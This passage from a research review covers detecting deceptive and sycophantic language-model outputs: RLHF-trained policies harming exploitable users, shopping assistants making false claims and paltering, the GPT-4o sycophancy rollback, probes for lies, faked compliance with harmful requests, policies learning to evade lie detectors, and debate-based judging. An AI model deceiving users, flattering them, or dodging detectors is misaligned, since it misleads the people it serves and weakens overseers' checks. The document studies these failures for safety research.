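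The policy could identify exploitable users even when the hints didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to tell them apart faster than it had from descriptions of their character. In another, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the policy could tell them apart only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others.

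Rare harm is hard to detect even with a decent judge. Suppose a judge flags 80% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and the policy harms only the 2% of users it can exploit. In 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so about three in four flags are false alarms. The harm raises the overall flag rate from 5% to only 6.5%, a difference that could easily pass for noise in a test with a few hundred prompts.

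General benchmarks have a bigger problem because their prompts may contain none of the hints that trigger the behaviour, in which case adding more prompts of the same kind would not help.

Williams and colleagues ran their trained policies on three public tests:

- 1,070 quiz questions, some with a remark about what the user thought the answer was
- 210 requests for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, some with a remark about whether the user liked or had written the piece
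- 400 unfinished sentences that might lead a model to produce toxic text

Training often had no effect on the scores, even for policies trained entirely on exploitable users. The policy trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the starting model. The tests measure related behaviour, but changing a quiz answer to please a user is quite different from telling an addict to take drugs.

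A policy trained in the advice setting also consistently lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them. The benchmarks therefore missed a learned behaviour that could spread to some new situations.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training made the benchmarks more misleading. Even when this data made up 75% of the mix, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training. Normally only the developer can do this, since outsiders don't have those conversations.

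### False claims from a shopping assistant

Factual errors are easier to study when there is a record of the truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where a customer sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant which ones have a particular feature. The assistant has a catalogue that may or may not list the feature. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards the truth.

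The researchers compared two Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They created 3,600 scenarios by varying what the catalogue recorded about the cheapest product. The table shows how often the assistant claimed this product had the requested feature.

| What the catalogue recorded | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
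| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

An LLM judge produced these figures, but it only had to identify what the assistant had claimed. The catalogue showed whether the claim had support. Being persuasive doesn't help a reply here, because the judge never has to decide whether to believe it.

Liang and colleagues report no human check of the judge's readings, but the judge's errors could hardly explain the results. If it misread up to one reply in ten each time, those errors could account for at most 20 percentage points of any rise, and the rises in the last two rows range from 52 to 64 points.

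A judge without the catalogue would have much more trouble detecting false claims. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. After RLHF, the assistant said all three microwaves had one, although the catalogue did not specify this for the cheapest. Nothing in the reply would have revealed the problem. The study therefore shows that a judge can measure false claims when it has the relevant record, but it does not show that a judge could detect them from the text alone.

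The researchers also tested whether the policy had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. They asked it directly whether the product had the feature and used the probability of a "yes" as its belief, $p$. They then compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 if it said that the product had the feature and 0 if it said that it did not:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

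Here $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims, and BI is the "Bullshit Index". The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs (or systematically reverse them) and near 1 when the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the policy mostly still had the information but no longer reliably reported it.

A simple automated check could therefore ask the policy the same question outside the sales conversation and compare the answers. It would catch only claims that the policy contradicts when asked directly, so it would miss sincere mistakes. As the researchers note, the probability of a single word may also be a poor measure of what a model believes.

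### True statements that mislead

Some of the replies became misleading by using true statements selectively, without stating anything false. Liang and colleagues call this paltering.

One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust, and asked for the cheapest one. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended a $302 model that had the filter. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 model, saying that it "may meet your requirement" and praising its price and convenience. The catalogue did not list that model's filter type. A judge that checked each sentence for falsehoods might have found none, even though the advice was worse.

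The researchers estimated the harm from different kinds of misleading language by relating each kind to how well customers' purchases served them. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their utility scale before RLHF and 0.89 after it, while the loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after). By this measure, paltering became the most harmful kind of misleading language, and it is also the kind that ordinary fact-checking is least likely to catch.

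### How well the judge agreed with people

Paltering has no simple gold label, so Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to identify it. They also used it to identify empty rhetoric, vague wording ("weasel words") and unverified claims. By the judge's labels, all four became more common after RLHF. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8% and vague wording by 26.8%. In two other sets of scenarios, on general advice and politics, the rises were between about 4% and 10%.

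The researchers checked o3-mini's judgments against those of 1,200 people, who assessed replies in 30 of the advice scenarios. Ten people judged each reply for each kind of language. The table compares o3-mini with the majority verdict. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how well the people agreed with one another, on a similar scale.

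| Kind of language | Judge's agreement with the majority | Cohen's kappa | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Empty rhetoric | 70.0% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Paltering | 70.0% | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Weasel words | 83.3% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The people barely agreed with each other, so their majority verdict is a weak standard. Some of the high raw agreement on weasel words would also be expected by chance, because one verdict was much more common than the other.

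o3-mini matched people's judgment every time at least 80% of them agreed. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but misleading language learned through RLHF matters most when it isn't obvious. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning before responding, and 89% to 96% of their responses agreed with it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

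The validation covered 30 scenarios and did not compare o3-mini's error rates before and after RLHF. The true rise in paltering would be larger than reported if o3-mini missed more of the policy's paltering after training, and smaller if it misclassified a more enthusiastic style as paltering. The counts of false claims about products are much firmer evidence because they depend on the catalogue rather than on a judgement about wording.

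### Small changes in measured deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained policies to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages, and the policy learned from the one that most of them preferred. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source, such as a product description or news article, and looked for misrepresentation or disinformation. Human evaluators checked these judgements.

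The table shows results for a version of the training that also taught the policy to predict the audience's comments. Each test set had 1,024 items, and the last column gives the percentages as numbers of messages.

| Type of falsehood | Policy | Rate, before → after | Approximate number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen3 8B | 0.91% → 1.27% | 9 → 13 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.28% → 2.60% | 23 → 27 |
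| Disinformation in elections | Qwen3 8B | 5.70% → 7.23% | 58 → 74 |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.08% → 6.41% | 52 → 66 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen3 8B | 1.66% → 4.79% | 17 → 49 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.78% → 5.53% | 80 → 57 |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media. That rise is large enough to be convincing, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation for Llama amounts to three or four sales pitches and could easily be due to chance. The changes in the election task could also be due to chance.

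The fall for Llama on social media could mean that the trained policy became more accurate, or that its falsehoods became harder for the judge, GPT-4o, to spot. In one post that Qwen or Llama wrote after training, for example, a death toll of at least 78 in the news article became 80. A judge could miss a change that small even when given the article.

People found some of the trained output more persuasive. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama policy's sales pitch 56.2% of the time. The researchers didn't report whether people were more likely to believe the false claims.

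Training on approval does not always increase deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, whose tuning included RLHF. The tuned versions were up to 70% less deceptive in a cooperative task about nutrition and up to 24% less in one about charity, but they were often more deceptive in negotiations and other tasks where deception could help them succeed. This fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which the same training can make a policy more or less truthful depending on what earns reward.

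### When users notice what a judge misses

User feedback can also carry information that a judge lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's complaint about the flaw. They kept the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, and could choose either or declare a tie.

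The researchers planted some of the flaws in answers from OpenAI's o3. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. The other flaws came from real conversations in which users had complained.

| Source of the flaw | Model that revised the answer | Comparisons | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
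| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3 8B | 274 | 54% |

The judge did worse with revisions from the stronger model. An error that Gemini 3 Flash fails to fix without help is probably subtle, and the revision that still contains it may be otherwise well written. A further test, using pairs of revisions from Qwen3 8B, supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it could fix the error only with feedback.

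The results for real complaints are less certain. An LLM judge that could see the feedback labeled each revision by whether it had fixed the problem. Its labels agreed well with human checks on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24), so some of the apparent failures in the last two rows may be labeling errors.

Nobody trained a policy on approval in this study, so it meets neither of the first two conditions, but it is relevant to how to combine users and judges. Replacing users' ratings with a judge's verdicts would remove some pressure to please people, but it could also discard corrections that only the users could make. A judge can check a specific complaint, while a thumbs-up shows only that the user was satisfied.

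### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from user ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

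Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence:

- Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good".
- A small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.
- No evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically.

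OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the reversal to complaints.

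People noticed the problem both before and after release, but the automated tests did not detect it. None of the release evaluations was designed to test for sycophancy, so this is not good evidence that automated judges can't recognise it. The user test relied on approval, which was also part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that the choice of prompts in these evaluations will matter a lot. A test based on quiz questions could miss a model that behaves badly only when someone describes a personal crisis or a risky plan.

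### Honesty checks before release

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it already evaluated models for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. It later said such problems could block future releases, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a precise measurement.

Published results can change after a model comes out. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2026) updated some alignment evaluations on September 22, 2026, and added the model's results on the new versions. It also corrected scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Comparisons between models are meaningful only when they use the same version of a test with the same settings.

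Even then, a model whose answers are flagged less often is not necessarily more honest, because the judge may miss more of its misleading answers. A developer would have to measure the judge's miss rate separately for each model, using a sample of answers checked by people with enough time and the relevant sources.

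## Reading the model's activations instead of its text

A persuasive answer can mislead any judge that relies on its wording. But the model that wrote it may still represent the answer as wrong, and researchers can use a probe to look for signs of this in the model's activations. Probes also take little compute. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies*, a linear probe needs one simple calculation per response and no extra run of the model.

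### How to build a probe

Researchers start with statements that they have labelled true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, which form a list of several thousand numbers. The simplest probe uses the average activations for true statements, $\mu_T$, and for false ones, $\mu_F$. It scores new activations $z$ by their position along the line between the two averages:

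$$s(z) = \frac{z \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad d = \mu_F - \mu_T$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 2) for true statements and (4, 6) for false ones. The direction $d$ is then (3, 4), and the averages score 2.2 and 7.2. An answer with activations (4, 2) scores 4, which is closer to 2.2 than to 7.2, so the probe classifies it as true.

Many probes use logistic regression instead, which learns a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that best separate the labelled examples:

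$$P(\text{false} \mid z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. Researchers also have to choose a layer, the tokens to read and a cut-off. Earlier work found that middle layers tend to work best, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). Some probes read only the last token of an answer, and others average over all its tokens. A common cut-off is the score that flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

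The training examples matter at least as much as these choices. Logistic regression will use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to truth. If every false statement in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction.

### The test on a policy trained with RLHF

Wen and colleagues used a probe that other researchers had designed to detect sleeper agents. It was trained on two short exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%.

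Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by adding a small neural network. They searched over layers and training settings, but the best result they reported for the probe was still little better than chance on their RLHF-trained model. Picking the best of many settings tends to overstate accuracy, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the failure.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* concludes that unintended sophistry may be inherently different from the intended kind. But a sleeper agent is also unusually easy to detect, because a probe could succeed by recognising the effect of the trigger in the prompt, without any information about whether the program works. An RLHF-trained policy has no trigger, so the probe has to find signs of the error itself.

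The test meets the first three conditions for a direct test but lacks a comparison with the model before RLHF. The probe might do equally badly on that model, so the test can't show whether RLHF caused the failure.

### Why the probe may have failed

The policy's activations may not have encoded whether its answers were wrong. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting programming model's accuracy at 35%, and RLHF barely changed correctness. A model that fails most problems may have no internal signal of which programs are wrong. On the reading task, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer most training questions, so the policy often had no basis for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

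The probe may also have been too weak. Von Klinski and colleagues tested it on lies that Llama 3.3 70B told while playing a role. For example, the model denies that the 1969 Moon landing was staged when answering as an ordinary assistant, but says it was staged when told to play a conspiracy theorist. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. The helpful-AI probe had an AUROC of 54.9% on these lies, while six other probes scored between 86% and 94%. Its failure in the RLHF test is therefore weak evidence about what a better probe could find.

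A third possibility is that reinforcement learning removed the information or changed how the model represents it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide evidence that this need not happen. They gave a model with 3 billion parameters a set of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. The model earned a reward $b$ for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It earned a reward $r$ for answering "underivable" only if it listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list.

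In one version of the task, the checker accepted 77% of the model's lists before training. An honest attempt therefore earned $0.77r$ on average, while a bluff always earned $b$, so honesty had the higher average reward only if $r$ was more than about 1.3 times $b$. Training used a ratio of $r$ to $b$ well below this, and the model learned to claim that underivable statements were derivable. A linear probe fitted before training could still predict from the model's activations whether a statement was derivable.

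That model could solve many of the problems before training, and its reward came from a checker rather than human approval. The result shows that a policy can learn to bluff while keeping the information a probe needs, but it can't establish whether Wen and colleagues' policy ever had that information.

Researchers could check this by giving the trained policy the full story and asking it the same reading questions several times, using neutral prompts that don't call for persuasion. They would then test probes only on the policy's original wrong answers to questions that it consistently answers correctly under those prompts. If few wrong answers remain, the policy's inability to answer the questions correctly would explain most of the failure.

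### Fake compliance with harmful requests

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that some models answer harmful requests with material that sounds dangerous but doesn't work. Probes detected this when judges of the text missed it. When given an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking compliance, many models chose to fake it.

The researchers also instructed more than 80 models to produce such fakes. The answers fooled all the output-based judges in the study, including two designed to assess accuracy separately from willingness to help. More capable models produced more convincing fakes.

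It is hard to verify whether a harmful answer would work, so the researchers tested their probes on mathematics. They identified problems that a model could solve when they were worded harmlessly. They then gave it versions with a harmful theme and told it to be dishonest if a request was harmful. If the model got one of these versions wrong, the error was probably deliberate. The table gives F1 scores for how well a probe and GPT-5 identified these errors. GPT-5 read the model's written reasoning and its answer.

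| Model | Probe's F1 score | GPT-5's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 32B | 80.4% | 86.5% |

On three larger models, the probe also flagged over 99% of the fake harmful answers and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests. The mathematics test matters because the probe could have separated these two groups by topic instead of dishonesty. The researchers also added the probe's direction to QwQ's activations as it generated text. Depending on the sign, this reduced the rate of deliberate errors to 5% or raised it to 96%, so the direction affects whether the model answers dishonestly.

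The probe's advantage over reading the text may be smaller than these results suggest. The probe averaged over the model's written reasoning, which often stated the plan to deceive. A judge that could read that reasoning did about as well. With models whose written reasoning was unfaithful, the probes gave no meaningful signal.

These are mostly cases of intended sophistry, since the models had instructions to deceive. The researchers also compared two model families before and after preference training, and found that the training had no significant effect on how often the models chose to fake. The study shows that activations can reveal deliberate errors, but it doesn't connect those errors to RLHF.

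### Lies that models learned in training

Most lie detectors are trained on models instructed to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested in *Did you lie?* whether these detectors also work on lies learned in training. They fine-tuned 13 models to behave in a certain way and deny it when asked. One kind of model assumed the user was female and used feminine word forms when translating into French, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

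After fine-tuning, a model may make a false claim because it learned the claim as a reflex or came to believe it, not because it is lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief it was hiding. The table compares median results on these models with results on the same base models when prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
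|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 85% → 52% | 91% → 75% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% → 65% | 87% → 75% |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 85% → 50% | 93% → 62% |

The probe on the answer still scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time (its AUROC). But it was almost useless at the cut-off researchers had chosen using ordinary answers. A few labelled lies of the right kind might let them choose a better one. Cut-offs can also distort published results. After Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error in earlier work, a probe's reported hit rate (the share of lies it catches) fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

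The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% when models had only been prompted to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline. GPT-5.5 Pro achieved 82% on the trained models by reading their reasoning, but the test favoured it because the conversations were chosen for their revealing reasoning.

These models learned to lie by imitating written examples rather than through rewards, and RLHF could affect activations differently. Nobody trained the models to evade the detectors, either.

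### What probes respond to

Von Klinski and colleagues checked what else their probes might be detecting. In the role-play test, every lie followed a prompt to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. They removed this clue by putting both lies and true answers after the character prompt.

They also built a test in which the correct answer broke an instruction. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", used the wrong brackets, while the incorrect one, "[11]", used the right ones. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

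| Probe's training data | Role-play lies | Same prompt for lies and truths | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 89.9% | 88.5% | 10.5% |
| The same facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86.2% | 43.8% | 17.0% |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 90.1% | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| Paired honest and deceptive replies | 90.6% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
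| Facts, including cases with instructions to answer wrongly | 98.0% | 97.6% | 100% |

An AUROC far below 50% means a probe systematically ranks true answers as more suspicious than false ones. The first four probes evidently scored answers as more truthful when they followed instructions. This is a particular concern for RLHF because persuasive wrong answers usually follow the user's instructions well.

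The researchers built the last probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising. Its role-play results are more informative, though other misleading correlations may remain.

Al Zami and colleagues removed differences in wording as well. They used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from four models. In one part, models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. From this part, they selected 190 replies by Llama with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, but no judge could tell which were which from the reply alone.

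The researchers built a direction in the model's activations from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two groups. The direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The questions themselves still differed, so their topics may have contributed to the separation.

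At cut-offs that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies across the benchmark on any model. Probes can provide information that the text lacks, but current ones miss many lies when false alarms have to be rare.

### Using a lie detector in training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps label preference data. They used about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, an honest reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

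The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it on the rest. They then simulated labellers who liked lies unless the probe exposed them. An undetected lie was worth 2, an honest reply 1 and a detected lie −1. In the Bradley-Terry model, labellers with these values prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives about 5% for the latter, which doesn't match its stated values.)

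If a policy lied without regard to the probe, and the probe caught a share $t$ of its lies, its average reward would be

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

Lying earns a higher expected reward than honesty only if $t$ is below one third. The probes in the experiment caught more than a third of the lies, so lying earned more reward only if the policy learned which lies the probes missed.

With GRPO, in which the policy tries out its own responses, policies often did learn this. When the probe's hit rate was below about 70%, they lied in over 85% of their replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of response pairs, kept the rate below 25% at realistic hit rates. These are three of the trained policies:

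| Training method | Probe's hit rate | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The drift penalty also mattered. With GRPO and a hit rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. At a hit rate of about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave recommend hit rates above 90%, training methods that explore less, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and a separate detector to check the result.

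Many of the undetected lies still scored higher than honest replies. A stricter cut-off could therefore have caught some of them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

The probe read the original model's activations, even when it scored text from the trained policy. The policy could therefore evade the probe only by changing its wording, not by hiding information in its own activations. In this respect the probe worked like a text judge, and the experiment does not show what a policy would learn if the probe read the policy's own activations.

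### Lies and sincere errors

Liars' Bench defines a lie as a statement that a model asserts but believes to be false. It counts as the model's belief whatever the model consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. The shopping assistant in the previous section often fit this definition, because it had the relevant information and misreported it. But a persuasive wrong answer doesn't have to be a lie. A policy that can't solve a programming problem may write a convincing program without any internal sign that the program fails.

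Even a good lie detector could be a poor judge of correctness, because some wrong answers are sincere errors. Suppose that 40 of 100 wrong answers are lies and 60 are sincere errors. A probe that flags 80% of the lies and 5% of the sincere errors catches 35 wrong answers. If the other 65 are accepted as correct, the probe's false positive rate as a judge of correctness is 65%.

Selective use of the truth is another difficulty, because a probe that looks for false statements might find one only in the conclusion.

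A probe can instead test for signs that a model doesn't know an answer. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction that does this. Such a probe might identify guesses that a policy presents with confidence, even if they aren't lies. But if the model is internally as confident in an error as in a correct answer, its activations may not reveal the error, and a judge would need evidence from outside the model.

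## Giving the judge help: debate, trained verifiers and outside checks

A judge that misses an error on its own may still recognise it when another model points it out or a program fails a test. Unlike peer prediction, the methods in this section keep the judge and either give it more information or retrain it.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Consultancy is closer to ordinary RLHF because the judge reads only the case for the answer under review.

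In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave debaters a passage that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit came from evidence the debaters quoted rather than from better checking. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered tasks, including mathematics and programming, in which the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

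People and models may also respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known technologies, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judges had only two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

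Among the language models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started out much more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. Panels didn't help the models. When every judge on a panel was a copy of the same model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

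### One objection from a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate closer to the problem of catching a policy's errors. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, either agrees or disagrees with it. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic may agree, it never has to argue against a solution it considers correct.

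The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to produce the exact output grid. The researchers used hidden tests and answer grids to label each answer right or wrong. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

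The table gives changes in percentage points. The fourth column compares full debate with consultancy. The last two columns compare a judge that read only the solution with one that also read the critic's opening message.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 | −35.0 | +1.8 |
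| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | −20.5 | +12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +8.5 | +33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | −0.6 | +3.4 |

The first row shows the most encouraging result for persuasive errors. The published shares imply that the judge's false positive rate fell from about 65% to 30%, with no increase in false alarms.

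Claude Opus 4.5's results show why the baseline matters. False positives, where it accepted a wrong solution, made up 27.7% of its verdicts with consultancy and 18.5% with debate, but only 16.0% when it judged the solution alone. The adviser's one-sided explanation had made it more likely to accept any solution, right or wrong, much as plain explanations did to the image judges in an earlier section. Debate removed most of that harm, and its advantage over judging alone came from rejecting far fewer correct solutions.

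### Why debate helped some judges

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. A node's subtree size is the number of nodes at or below it. The proposed program failed to reject some impossible totals. On its own, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic supplied a formula for the smallest possible total, which is 5 for a tree with three nodes. The judge then tried an input of three nodes and a total of 3, found that the program would build a tree with the wrong total, and rejected the program.

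gpt-oss-20b tended to stop checking when a critic was present. It did its own verification in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail on an input of zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

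Claude Opus classified this behaviour, and no person checked its classifications. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and in each of them the debater and the judge came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the three pairings that benefited also made gains in mathematics.

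Using a stronger judge brought most of the benefit of debate. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model raised macro-F1 without a critic from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score with debate stayed at about 0.84. Removing some of the more elaborate instructions to be sceptical also raised the smaller judge's unaided score, to 0.75. With both changes, debate no longer had a significant advantage over consultancy, although the critic's opening message still added 5.7 points to the score of a judge that otherwise saw only the solution.

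In the pairings that benefited, speeches after the critic's opening message changed the verdict on at most 6% of problems and did not improve accuracy. The opening message is also the cheapest part of the procedure. For the larger Qwen pairing, judging a solution cost about 1.6 cents alone, 2.1 cents with the critic's opening and 5.9 cents with the full debate. For the Claude pairing, the corresponding costs were 43 cents, 76 cents and $1.55. These figures exclude the cost of writing the solution.

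The experiment meets only the third condition for a direct test, because it had gold labels but did not study what the proposers had learned through RLHF. A critic that finds counterexamples would help catch wrong programs that pass simple tests. It would help less with errors it shares, since most of the critics' own mistakes were approving wrong solutions.

### Critics that invent errors

Critics also sometimes called correct solutions wrong. In a problem about a tournament, the critic traced a correct program by hand but left out the step that lowers a counter at the end of each pass. Without that step, the traced program never reached its main calculation and returned −1 instead of the expected 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its trace. Elasky and colleagues warn that a trace like this is plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program.

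Wrongful objections made up 3.0% to 10.7% of the critics' decisions in programming, but at most 1.7% in the puzzles. A false rule for a puzzle is harder to make convincing because it has to fit several worked examples, whereas a false trace of a program can look right unless somebody goes through the program line by line.

Judges also invented errors. In one debate, both participants correctly described a working program, but the judge claimed that it would overwrite the last item of a list. The line just above the one the judge cited prevents that. The researchers suspect that the original prompt encouraged judges to invent errors by telling them to build their own counterexamples.

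Running the program on the disputed input would have settled the zero case, the tournament case and this one, without a better debater.

### Does the gain survive training?

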